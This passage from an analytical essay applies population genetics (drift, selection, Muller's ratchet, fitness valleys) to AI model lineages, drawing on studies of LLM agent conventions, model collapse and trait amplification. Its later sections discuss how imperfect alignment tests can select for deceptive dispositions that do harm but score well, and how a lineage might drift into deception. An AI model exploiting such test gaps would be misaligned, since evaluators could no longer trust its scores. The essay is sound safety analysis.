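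*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a regularity that appears in every run may not count as a norm, because a convention is usually something that could have turned out otherwise. On this view, the same word could be a convention in a group of ten agents but a fixed product of the model in a group of ten thousand.

In these simulations, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reused the recorded probabilities but gave agents fixed neighbours, in groups of 1,000 to 100,000. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every network. The two exceptions were both GPT-4o pairs, one of them "he" and "she". When all agents could meet, "she" won 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with more. When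 each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 per cent with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. Larger groups made the outcome more certain in both arrangements, but the winning word depended on the network.

### Opinions and the starting majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) used opinions instead of these words, most of which carry little moral weight as labels in a game. Its 100 pairs of opinions include "rehabilitative justice" against "punitive justice", "right to die" against "preservation of life at all costs", and a few trivial ones, such as "pizza" against "pasta". The researchers tested nine models, usually in groups of 50. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of everyone else's opinions and states which opinion it supports. It has no memory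 of earlier steps and gets no reward for agreeing.

Two numbers described the agents' choices well for almost all models and opinions. *Conformity*, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and *bias*, b, measures its leaning towards one of the opinions. If d is that opinion's lead (its share of the group minus the other opinion's share), an agent chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2β(d + b)))

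With β = 2 and b = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group picks the favoured opinion 60 per cent of the time. When 90 per cent of the group opposes that opinion, the agent picks it only 6 per cent of the time, and the opposing majority sustains itself. The tipping point is at about 60 per cent opposition, below which the group tends to move towards the favoured opinion and above which it tends to move away.

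Group size then has a different effect from the one in Tanaka's formula. With these numbers, chance leads a group of ten that starts evenly split to adopt the disfavoured opinion more than a quarter of the time. It also leads a group of ten that starts 70 to 30 against the favoured opinion to adopt that opinion more than a quarter of the time. With a hundred agents, each probability falls to between 2 and 4 per cent. Whether a larger group follows its bias more or less reliably therefore depends on which side of the tipping point it starts on.

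In the experiments, groups of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" and always settled on it when they started evenly split. When 70 per cent of agents started with the opposing opinion, some runs settled on each opinion. When 90 per cent did, virtually every run settled on the opposing one. With "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", groups settled on the opinion the model favoured whatever the starting split. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that a group could get stuck on the opinion its model disfavoured for more than 60 per cent of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with a Gemini model and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini.

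The experiments also measured conformity and bias in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500, for three models and three opinion pairs. Conformity stayed level or rose slightly in larger groups, while bias tended to shrink, perhaps because a long list of other opinions outweighs the agent's own leaning. As bias shrinks, the tipping point moves closer to an even split, so a smaller initial majority can lock the group into its opinion. The agents' effective advantage thus changed with group size (N), whereas Kimura's formula treats the two as independent. A tighter cap might strengthen the bias it was meant to neutralise, though a test of three opinion pairs is weak evidence for that.

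Some earlier work found a critical size above which groups of language-model agents fail to agree. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), agents that have to read a very long list of opinions lose track of which side is ahead, and their conformity drops below the level that agreement requires.

### From conversations to successors

Each individual in these experiments is a running agent with its own memory. In most of the groups, every agent ran on the same model, so the whole group would have counted as one version under a limit on distinct versions, and the limit would not have restricted its size. A limit on running instances could have reduced N only by making the groups smaller. Suppose a company runs 800 agents in a hundred separate groups of eight, with the bias from the first column of the table above. About 69 groups should settle on the favoured label and 31 on the other.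 If the same 800 agents all talk to each other, the favoured label practically always wins.

Stating an opinion also differs from acting on it. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) studies something a little closer to moral choice, using a game in which agents decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Its main effects on behaviour largely held when contributing groups ranged from three to eight agents, in communities of 12 or 16. That range is too narrow to rule out a crossover like the ones Flint and colleagues found, some of which required hundreds or thousands of agents.

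Newer models do not necessarily hold their positions better. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) assigned agents a side in a policy dispute. Agents of all five models tested without input from others kept their side for 20 rounds. In discussion, groups running the older GPT-4.1 stayed divided into camps, while groups running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned theirs. The "alignment drift" of the title means this loss of the assigned position during discussion, not random drift. The comparison was between models, not group sizes.

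A shared word or opinion in these experiments exists only in the agents' memories or in the list of current opinions. If the company clears both, the convention disappears, but the model's bias stays in its weights and affects the next group in the same way. A small group's chance outcome would outlast the group only if later agents inherited its notes or the company trained a new model on what the agents had said.

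## Experiments on models trained on other models' output

When a company trains a new model on text that an older model wrote, the new model inherits some of the older model's behaviour, even if no weights pass between them. The practice is common. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites documented cases in which models wrote more than 98 per cent of the data for the alignment stage of training.

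Suppose a company runs one model, collects 1,000 of its answers and trains the successor on those alone. If the old model objects to a bad instruction in one answer out of a thousand on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains no objections, and the successor then cannot learn to object from it. The sample of answers is the population that drifts, so N is 1,000 even though only one model is running. A cap on copies need not change N, because a single model can write a thousand answers or a million.

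### Drift in a training sample

Gilestro, a life scientist at Imperial College London, built the simplest version of this process. A model is a list of items, such as facts, skills or habits, each with a probability. A child model gets n random draws from its parent's list and takes the frequencies in that sample as its own probabilities. This is exactly the Wright-Fisher model, with draws in place of individuals. Diversity, H, is the chance that two random draws give different items. If it starts at H₀, its expected value after t generations is

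H₀ × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

The rule used to make the predictions for Buri's flies also applies here. A model with ten equally common ways of answering a question has an initial diversity (H₀) of 0.9. If each successor learns from 100 answers, expected diversity falls to 0.33 after a hundred generations. If each learns from 10,000, it falls only to 0.89.

Rare items can disappear with little change in average diversity, though. In a sample of 10,000 answers, something that the parent does once in 10,000 answers has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the first generation, while diversity falls by only 0.01 per cent. *Model collapse*, the deterioration of models trained for several generations on model output, usually starts with such rare content.

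Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested whether drift alone could explain such losses in real text. Le used chains of very simple models that predicted each word from the two before it, with each model generating the training text for the next. Each chain began with 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or from *Moby-Dick*. After twelve generations, only about a fifth of the rare words were left. Drift calculated from the word frequencies, with nothing fitted to the results, predicted the surviving share to within 3 percentage points at every generation.

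The drift prediction failed for OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model. After the model had been trained on its own output for ten generations, the training text still had 59 per cent of its rare words, compared with the predicted 33 per cent. Every generation restarted from the same pretrained weights, and Le thinks lost words kept coming back from those weights. In a separate experiment with 2,000 invented facts, models that inherited their predecessor's weights recalled more when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed. Inherited weights might likewise preserve both good dispositions and ones the company wants to remove.

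### Networks that smooth and networks that sharpen

Gilestro also found that trained networks do not copy their samples exactly. Two kinds of sequence-generating network *smoothed* their samples, giving some probability to items they had never seen. They lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts, but they also preserved errors. An image generator *sharpened* its samples by concentrating on the most common items, and it lost diversity faster. Gilestro could reproduce both effects by adding one adjustable number to the copying step. For smoothing, that number is a mutation rate towards a prior, much like the prior that comes to dominate in Griffiths and Kalish's chains of learners.

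The image generator, a variational autoencoder, started with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. Each new copy learned only from digits the previous copy had generated. After fifteen generations, the thirty kinds had become one blurred shape. When real digits made up about 10 per cent of each generation's training data, all thirty kinds survived.

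This result overstates the effect of chance alone, because sharpening also favours whatever is already common, as agents in a naming game do when they exaggerate a majority. Gilestro's exact-copying model needed only about 5 per cent real data to keep 95 per cent of its diversity, and Gilestro attributes the image generator's need for more real data to its sharpening.

### Why the number of real samples matters more than their share

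Percentages are a misleading way to state how much real data a lineage needs. If each generation learns from n inherited samples and m fresh real ones, diversity in Gilestro's copying model eventually settles at the source's diversity multiplied by

m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

When m is much smaller than n, this is close to 2m/(2m + 1), which does not depend on n. Doubling the inherited sample halves the real data's share of the total, but it also halves the drift they must offset. One real sample per generation therefore keeps about two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten keep about 95 per cent, whether the model inherits two hundred samples or two million. Conservation biologists use a similar rule of thumb, one migrant per generation, to keep small populations from losing genetic diversity.

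Rare items need far more real samples. The last column of the table gives the chance that one generation's real samples include an item that makes up a thousandth of the real data.

| Real samples per generation | Long-run share of the source's diversity | Chance of including the rare item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 10 | 95 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 100 | 99.5 per cent | 10 per cent |
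| 1,000 | 99.95 per cent | 63 per cent |

An item with frequency p therefore needs at least about 1/p real samples per generation, and even then it may vanish when the next model draws its sample. Le's results show the same gap between overall diversity and rare items. When a tenth of each generation's text (about 3,000 words) came fresh from Darwin's book, only 49 per cent of the rare words survived, although the formula implies that almost all the overall diversity should survive.

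The topic of the real data also matters. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of allocating the same number of real samples. Using them all on one topic kept about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading them across all ten kept 7 per cent. A developer worried about losing a particular safety behaviour would presumably do better to add examples of that behaviour than general human text. The count rule can also work against developers. Gilestro cites a finding that about 250 documents can install a rare behaviour in models of very different sizes, even when the largest learn from twenty times as much data as the smallest.

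The changes the formula describes take a very long time when samples are large. If each model in a lineage learned from a million independent samples, the lineage would lose only about 0.002 per cent of its diversity in twenty generations with no real data, and ten real samples per generation would take tens of thousands of generations to have their full effect. If a common disposition changes noticeably within a few generations of such a lineage, sampling error is unlikely to be the reason.

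### When fewer models write the training text

A cap on versions would leave fewer different models to write training text for the next one. This matters less for very rare items. Gilestro proves that if a child learns from the average output of several parents, a rare item is more likely to be present in the mixture but proportionally less frequent there, and the two effects cancel. More common items, which the child would usually see several times, are less likely to be lost with several parents than with one.

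Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, trained eight small language models for five generations on a shared pool of the models' own writing, restarting each model from its original weights every generation. When all the models contributed equally to the pool, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. The title uses "drift" to mean any gradual change. The change here was hardly random, since all eight models moved in nearly the same direction and a second run with different random seeds went the same way.

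Liu and Han then let one model, Microsoft's Phi-2, write 90 per cent of the pool. The other models mostly changed more slowly than they had with equal shares, and after five generations they were about two and a half generations behind, but they ended up no closer to Phi-2's style. In a pool where Phi-2 was the largest contributor, replacing half the text with human writing also slowed the change, by nearly two generations, without much altering its direction. If values behaved like style, a cap that concentrated the supply of text might affect how fast models change more than where they end up. However, the experiment measured only style, and only in models with one to three billion parameters.

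Some changes that look like drift have come from a software setting. Language models use random numbers to choose words. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, can give every request in a batch the same random numbers. With a fixed seed, the same numbers also recur in every generation, so their effects build up as they would under selection instead of partly cancelling. After three generations with these repeated numbers in one chain, a favoured phrase still opened 46 per cent of samples even when each request had its own seed. Without the repetition, five of the eight models tested changed slowly, while three became incoherent even though their diversity scores stayed high.

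### Filters between one model and the next

People and programs usually filter generated text before a later model learns from it. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, distinguishes this selection from the drift that occurs when models reuse unfiltered text. Drift doesn't change a word's expected frequency, but a filter can raise or lower it.

Riis analyses simple text generators that choose each word from the few words before it but can also look several words ahead and drop continuations that would fail. If they publish whatever they generate, which Riis calls *descriptive* publication, the public record settles into a state where looking ahead no longer helps and any structure too long for the generators' short memory has disappeared. Longer structure can survive under *normative* publication, which rewards correctness, quality or novelty. Riis proves this for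 gradual filters whose standard requires such structure, but not for all quality filters.

Filtering the published record affects later models through their training data. Riis shows that a model trained to predict the next word reproduces the statistics of that record as closely as it can. If editors remove every text in which a model admits uncertainty, later models will learn from a record without such admissions, however many copies of the earlier model were running. Riis adds that publishing only successes can help later models imitate finished work, but may deprive them of failed attempts that could teach them debugging or proof search.

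In Le's simple word models, the survival of rare words depended heavily on the filter applied to the generated samples. On Darwin's text, keeping a random half of the samples preserved 20 per cent of the rare words, the same as no filter. Keeping the samples most similar to a separate part of the book preserved only 2 per cent, because typical sentences contain few rare words. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56 per cent, but the resulting models predicted human text worse than those trained without a filter.

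Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compared filters on two models with about seven billion parameters over ten generations. They measured how consistently the text used similar sentence structures for similar meanings. Without a filter, this score rose for three generations to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. It also rose and then fell when they started from artificially regular text, which suggests that the models' own biases contributed, not just noise in the original text. Keeping the 70 per cent of passages that did best on tests of whether a reader could recover their content prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70 per cent did not.

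### From lost abilities to changed values

These experiments leave little doubt that models can lose words, images and general ability when they learn mainly from model output. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), for example, reports that after five generations, a small model's *perplexity* on real text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, was 2.13 times that of a control trained on real data. The ratio was 1.46 for a larger model.

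There is much less evidence about values. A safety behaviour that comes up once in 10,000 conversations might disappear as a rare word does. If the sample is large, sampling alone is unlikely to remove a disposition that affects most answers, but biases in training or data selection could still change it.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied one such disposition, the association of occupations with men or women. They repeatedly trained a model with half a billion parameters on biographies it had written itself. In one version, a measure of how unequally it recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. In another, it rose to 18.8 after two rounds, then fell back to 13.5. They argue that bias grows before standard measures deteriorate much. This is plausible for the first round, when the bias measure had already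 risen and a general knowledge score had hardly moved. By the fifth round, however, that score had fallen from 42 to 32 per cent in the first version and to about the level of random guessing in the second. Perplexity kept improving, but they calculated it on each round's training data, which the model had partly written itself.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a mystical manner they call "bliss". They gave a model one of the traits and then in each cycle trained a fresh copy of the original model on its predecessor's output. Most traits persisted or faded. In the experiments where models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later.

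Sample size had roughly the effect expected from drift. With 250 or 1,000 samples per cycle, the bliss trait stayed nearly constant. With 30 or 40 samples, a superstitious optimism could grow until the model answered almost entirely in lucky emojis, but it faded instead when the data that first installed it contained two extra examples. Roe and colleagues reran four cases of amplification ten times each, changing only the random seeds of the later cycles. Most reruns did not repeat the growth. Sycophancy grew again in five of its ten reruns, and the optimism in none. Traits faded more often than they grew, which should not happen under drift alone. They probably did so because every cycle restarted from a model that lacked them.

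The main exception was a training method that rewards a model for preferring one answer to another. Roe and colleagues always labelled the latest model's answers as better than the original model's, and continued training from the latest weights. Traits grew reliably across many settings, but the growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. This looks like selection in a constant direction, with effects that accumulated because each model inherited the previous one's weights. The chain had only one model at a time.

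All the training data were synthetic, and the examples used to instill the traits were extreme. According to *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, a summary of the work, the researchers chose this setup because more realistic ones had produced no amplification. They scored each trait on only twelve questions, so small changes would have been hard to detect.

### A judge that chooses the training data

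The closest test of how selection changes values used two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. A researcher trained them either to prefer risky gambles or to describe themselves as writing insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the researcher trained the model on those. The researcher then used separate prompts to measure the value again on a scale from 0 to 1. For gambling, the score was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option.

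Two measurements predicted most of what happened. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the value scores among the six candidates for a prompt. *Agreement* is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Both are averages over the round's prompts. Multiplying them gives the expected difference between the answers the judge keeps and the whole pool, and this corresponds to the selection term of the Price equation. If the candidates average 0.4, with a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should average about 0.55, and so should the next model. (The best two of six normally distributed scores average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the product needs almost no correction.)

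The rule predicts that the next model's value will equal the average of the kept answers. Over 340 rounds, its mean error was 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. The advantage was much larger for whole runs, where the researcher forecast the final value from first-round measurements alone with a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. Most of the change in value came in the first few rounds.

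If every candidate chooses the gamble, the spread is zero, and even a judge that strongly favors safe answers has no effect. In one such case, the researcher added answers from the original model, which restored the spread and allowed the judge to move the value again. In another run, the value had climbed close to its maximum, and a new judge that always preferred the least risky answer reversed the climb. These interventions might be useful for steering a lineage, but the researcher tried each only once.

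Chance still affected the outcome. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, the value rose in some and fell in others. The judge's agreement depended on which candidates it saw, and training kept changing the candidates, so small chance differences could reverse the direction of selection. Adding random error to the forecast reproduced the scatter of final values quite well, with a standard deviation of 0.387 in simulations and 0.370 in the real runs. A copy cap would not have changed these results, because each run already had only one model at a time. The company's choice of judge and the variety of candidate answers would matter much more than a cap.

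The experiment tested two traits in two small models over short loops, using only one method of training on the selected answers. The insecure-code score came from the model's answers to three questions about its own coding habits, so the score could change without any change in the code the model writes.

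## Harmful changes that small populations keep, and how to undo them

A company that retires systems it catches lying relies on selection to keep the rest honest. Biologists call this *purifying selection* because it removes variants instead of spreading new ones. A copy cap weakens purifying selection for the same reason it weakens selection for selfish values. In a small population, a variant that the company rarely chooses to copy can still take over by luck.

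In this section, a change is "harmful" if it makes the company less likely to copy the system that has it. A defect in honesty is harmful in this sense if the company tests for honesty. If the company only counts finished tasks, the defect may be neutral or even favoured, and purifying selection will not remove it, however large the population is.

### Slightly harmful variants

Kimura's neutral theory divided most mutations into those harmful enough for selection to remove and those that make no difference. His colleague Tomoko Ohta thought that many fall in between. Her *nearly neutral theory*, published in 1973, holds that slightly harmful mutations behave like neutral ones in small populations, while selection removes them from large ones. In an interview with Sridhar (*Revisiting Ohta 1973*, 2020), Ohta traced the idea to her work on Kimura's formula. She knew that a mutation's chance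 of fixation changes smoothly as its effect goes from slightly helpful to slightly harmful.

*Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* gives rough boundaries for when selection or chance determines a harmful mutation's fate, based on the effective population size multiplied by the mutation's disadvantage. Selection determines it when the product is well above 10, chance when it is well below 1, and both matter in between. In an effective population of a thousand, only mutations with disadvantages well below 0.1 per cent escape selection almost entirely, whereas in one of ten, even those with disadvantages of 1 or 2 per cent do.

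Ohta expected Kimura to criticise the paper, so she submitted it without showing him. Other evolutionary biologists objected that genes would deteriorate if harmful mutations kept spreading. Part of her answer came from RNA, in which some sections of the molecule pair up with others. If a harmful mutation breaks a pair, a second mutation that restores the pairing is beneficial. More generally, a damaged population has more ways to improve than a perfect one, so its decline slows and can stop when beneficial and harmful replacements balance.

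A few beneficial mutations that spread can balance many slightly harmful ones if their effects are larger. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* reports this balance in simulations of 20,000 individuals, where harmful mutations arose 2,000 times as often as beneficial ones. But a population of ten would wait 2,000 times as long for each beneficial mutation to arise, so it could decline much further before reaching a balance.

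### The drift barrier

Selection also stops refining a trait once the advantage of the next improvement falls below roughly 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size. The geneticist Michael Lynch calls this limit the *drift barrier*. Suppose engineers could correct a series of defects in a system's honesty. Correcting the worst would raise its chance of being copied by 16 per cent, the next by 8 per cent, then 4 per cent, and so on. With an effective population of a thousand, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, and the first eight corrections exceed it. With an effective population of ten, the threshold is 10 per cent. Only the first correction exceeds it, and chance can easily undo the others.

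Lynch developed the idea to explain why some organisms copy their DNA much more accurately than others. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues report in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate* that humans have about 1,600 times as many mutations per DNA letter per generation as the single-celled *Tetrahymena*. Lynch (2016) argues that selection generally favours greater accuracy, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. In an asexual population, the advantage of more accurate copying equals the number of harmful mutations it prevents per individual per generation. Once that number falls below about 1/Ne, chance overwhelms selection for further accuracy.

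Among the species Lynch compared, the mutation rate of protein-coding DNA fell roughly 5.5-fold for each tenfold increase in effective population size. Lafond and colleagues call the drift barrier the dominant theory of mutation rates, but note that it leaves much of the variation unexplained and that other differences between species are hard to rule out. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* casts doubt on whether it explains differences among mammals. The theory probably describes a real limit on small populations but doesn't explain every difference in accuracy.

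Something similar applies to traits that have a best value, such as how readily an AI system should defer to its operators. Lynch (2018), in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, calculated how far a population's average wanders when selection always pulls it towards the same optimum. If mutation exerts only a weak pull of its own, the typical distance is

√[(ω² + σ²) / (2Ne)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait within the population, and ω measures how weakly selection acts against departures from the optimum. If σ is 1 and ω is 3, a company copies a system three standard deviations from the optimum about 61 per cent as often as one at the optimum. The population's average is then typically 0.7 standard deviations from the optimum when Ne is 10, but only 0.07 when Ne is 1,000. Under the tighter cap, even a company with sensible standards would usually have systems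 that are noticeably too deferential or not deferential enough.

### Muller's ratchet

Small asexual populations have a more serious problem when harmful mutations keep occurring. Suppose every individual inherits its parent's defects and sometimes adds new ones, and no mutation repairs a defect. If chance eliminates all the individuals with the fewest defects, the population can't produce any with so few again. The group with the next-fewest defects becomes the best, until chance eliminates that too. Each such loss is a click of *Muller's ratchet*, named after the geneticist Hermann Muller.

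John Haigh analysed the standard model in 1978. Each individual acquires an average of U new harmful mutations per generation, and each mutation lowers reproduction by a proportion s. In a very large population these two forces come into balance. As Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, show, if parents' candidates carry an average of α mutations before selection, selection reduces the average to α(1 − s) and new mutations then add U. The average stops changing when

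α = α(1 − s) + U

which gives α = U/s. The number of mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent rare events, so a share e^(−U/s) of the population has none. The expected size of the least-damaged class is therefore

n₀ = N e^(−U/s)

With U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the average individual carries five harmful mutations and about 0.7 per cent of individuals carry none. That is about seven individuals in a population of 1,000 but fewer than one in a population of 100, so the smaller population cannot maintain a class without harmful mutations. Larger defects are easier to resist. If s is 0.1, the least-damaged class in a population of 100 should contain about 37 individuals.

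The ratchet does not stop as soon as n₀ exceeds one, because a class of seven can easily disappear by chance. Etheridge and colleagues found a rule of thumb based on

γ = U / [s × ln(NU)]

Clicks become extremely rare when γ is below about 0.5. With the same U and s, γ is 1.09 for a population of 1,000, so the ratchet clicks often. Getting γ down to 0.5 would take a population of about 220,000. This may be an overestimate, because when NU is very large the ratchet can slow down at higher values of γ.

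In a population of ten, a 2 per cent disadvantage is almost neutral. If one of the ten systems acquires a new defect of this size each generation, a defect spreads to all ten about once every ten to twelve generations. After a hundred generations, the systems would do about 15 to 18 per cent worse than the original. Comparing the ten with each other would not reveal this decline, because they would all share the same defects.

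Biologists have observed the ratchet in experiments. It may help explain the decay of the Y chromosome and the absence of long-lived asexual lineages, according to *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* (Metzger and Eule, 2013). *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes how the ratchet can accelerate in a "mutational meltdown", in which harmful mutations shrink a population and the smaller population accumulates them faster. A company that refilled its ten slots every month would keep its population from shrinking, but harmful changes would still accumulate.

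Sex can reverse the ratchet, because two parents with different defects can have a child with neither. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* modelled a population of a thousand plants that mostly reproduce asexually. Without recombination, the population would lose its least-damaged class once every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the formula and the harm per mutation. A recombination rate of 6 per cent restored that class within one generation. Merging several AI models may sometimes bring the same benefit, but merging weights does not reliably pick the sound part from each parent.

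### Self-copying programs

In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) tested the effects of population size using Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. They ran a hundred populations at each of several sizes for 250,000 generations. Forty-seven of the populations with ten programs died out, compared with one of those with twenty and none of those with thirty or more.

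The programs in the extinct populations had grown longer, which gave errors more places to occur, and had accumulated harmful mutations until their offspring could no longer reproduce. When LaBar and Adami held the mutation rate per program constant regardless of length, none of the populations of ten died out. Extinction therefore depended heavily on both population size and the number of errors per copy, which engineers can control separately.

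LaBar and Adami (2017) later found, in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, that small populations can also become less vulnerable to drift. They ran populations of 100 and 10,000 programs for 100,000 generations. They then took the most common program from each, started new populations of 50 from it and let these evolve for another 1,000 generations. Programs from the small populations lost a median of 1 per cent of their fitness, while those from the large populations lost 6 per cent.

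In programs from small populations, a median of 11 per cent of possible mutations were slightly harmful, compared with 31 per cent in programs from large populations. The small-population programs had a larger share of neutral mutations, and of mutations harmful enough for selection to remove even in a small group. LaBar and Adami conclude that small populations cannot stay on a fitness peak where many mutations are slightly harmful, because they keep drifting off it. They tend to remain where most mutations are either harmless or seriously harmful.

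To check this explanation, they ran small populations in which harmful mutations could not occur. These populations reached higher fitness, but their programs lost a median of 5 per cent of their fitness when exposed to drift. So robustness seems to have evolved because of harmful mutations, not just because the populations were small.

The protection has a cost and requires suitable peaks. The small populations ended at a median fitness of 1.85 times their ancestor's, compared with 2.05 for the large ones. In the simplest mathematical model, which has one robust peak and one slightly higher fragile peak, the population size at which the two are equally likely is

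1 + ln(1/κ) / (2ε)

where ε is the difference in height and κ, which is less than 1, is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. If κ is 0.01 and the robust peak is 1 per cent lower, the critical size is about 231. With no robust peak within reach, a small population would just decline.

Developers might imitate this by designing AI systems to fail obviously when something goes slightly wrong. Such systems would be easier to keep sound under a cap than ones that degrade in steps too small to notice. But robust programs in Avida preserve their ability to reproduce, and an AI lineage that evolved the same robustness could preserve a trait its developers dislike just as reliably.

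### Crossing to another peak

Drift can also move a population through a worse state to a better one. Suppose an AI design can improve only through an intermediate version that does worse. That version is much more likely to take over by chance in a small population than in a large one. Another mutation can then produce the better design, which selection favours. Biologists call this crossing a *fitness valley*.

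Sewall Wright based his *shifting-balance theory* on this possibility in the 1930s. He imagined a species split into many small, partly isolated groups. Drift takes one group across a valley, selection takes it up a higher peak, and its migrants then spread the successful combination of traits to the other groups. The AI equivalent would be many developers with a few versions each, where one developer finds a better design by chance and the others adopt it.

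R. A. Fisher doubted that populations get stuck on isolated peaks, since with enough traits there is usually some change that would help. In 1997 Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli argued that Wright's full process needs unlikely conditions, because groups must be isolated enough to drift but connected enough to spread the result. They found little evidence for it in nature and thought ordinary selection could explain most adaptation. Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight defended Wright, partly because selection among groups of beetles had worked in experiments. AI developers copy one another quickly, which would help a better design spread but leaves little of the isolation Wright's theory requires.

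The evidence for crossing a fitness valley is stronger than the evidence for the whole theory. In Avida, the surviving populations of ten programs evolved a median of four new abilities, compared with one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000 and none at intermediate sizes. The small populations often evolved these abilities through slightly harmful additions to their code that later mutations made useful. Large populations instead relied on rare additions that helped immediately.

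The count of abilities excludes the populations that died out, so it makes small populations look safer than they were. When LaBar and Adami made deletions in the programs nine times as common as insertions, small populations no longer evolved more abilities than large ones, and only one population of ten died out. A cap would therefore not necessarily make AI development more inventive. A new peak is also better only by the standard that determines which systems get copied, so a lineage could cross a valley from honest behaviour to a form of deception that gets it copied more.

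### Weak screening and firm rejection

Suppose one of ten systems acquires a misaligned disposition, and a developer's screening makes misaligned systems less likely than aligned ones to become parents. The Moran formula gives the chance that the disposition still spreads to all ten.

| Reduction in a misaligned system's chance of becoming a parent | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
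| 1 per cent | 9.6 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 7.9 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 3 per cent | Practically zero |
| 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent | Practically zero |

Screening that lowers a misaligned system's chance of being copied by 5 per cent works very well in a population of a hundred systems but hardly at all in a population of ten. If a misaligned newcomer appeared once every ten generations, its disposition would take over a population of ten about once in 130 generations despite this screening. Screening that halved the chance of being copied would reduce this to about once in 10,000 generations under the same cap.

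Biologists rely on this difference when they measure mutation rates. In a *mutation-accumulation experiment*, they repeatedly restart each line of organisms from a single individual, which makes drift as strong as possible. Lynch notes that nearly all mutations then build up as if they were neutral, except those that kill their carriers or make them sterile. Even a line restarted from one individual cannot pass on a defect that prevents reproduction. A developer who never copies a system that fails a safety test gets the same protection for as long as the test detects the defect.

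Strict rejection can make traits that the test does not measure drift faster. If only two of ten systems pass and all the successors come from those two, the effective population falls to about two. A developer who tests strictly for honesty could therefore lose an unrelated good trait, unless many candidates pass or the developer tests for that trait too.

### Screening with an imperfect test

A strict test can also spread the defect it is meant to remove. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models, each with a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value, which is how good or harmful it is, and a separate effect on an alignment test. A belief is deceptive if it does harm but improves the test result. Models that score well become parents more often.

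The outcome depended mainly on the correlation between test results and true value. If beliefs follow a bivariate normal distribution, the expected share that is deceptive before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

where ρ is the correlation. The share is 25 per cent when the test reveals nothing about value and still about 10 per cent when the correlation is 0.8. In simulations with an uninformative test, selection raised the deceptive share to about 35 per cent, because it favoured every belief that scored well, good or bad. With a perfect correlation, the share was zero.

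Stronger selection did not solve the problem. In one set of simulations, the final deceptive share stayed between 19 and 21 per cent across a wide range of selection strengths, and stronger selection mostly made populations settle sooner. Eicher then drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of beliefs, about 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these two figures directly probably exaggerates the effect of selection, because the other clusters can also contain harmful beliefs that test well.

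When evaluators gradually became better at recognising true value, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points compared with the baseline, but test scores also fell. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs, without improving the evaluators, slightly reduced true value. The combination of changing tests, improving evaluators and new mutations worked best, lowering the deceptive share by 8.7 points without a significant loss in test scores.

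Eicher did not vary population size in these main comparisons, and the beliefs are numbers in a simulation, not measurements of real models. The results still show why replacing weak screening with strict screening is not enough. Strict screening removes only traits that fail the test, so a harmful trait that passes can spread as reliably as a good one.

### Checksums and reference copies

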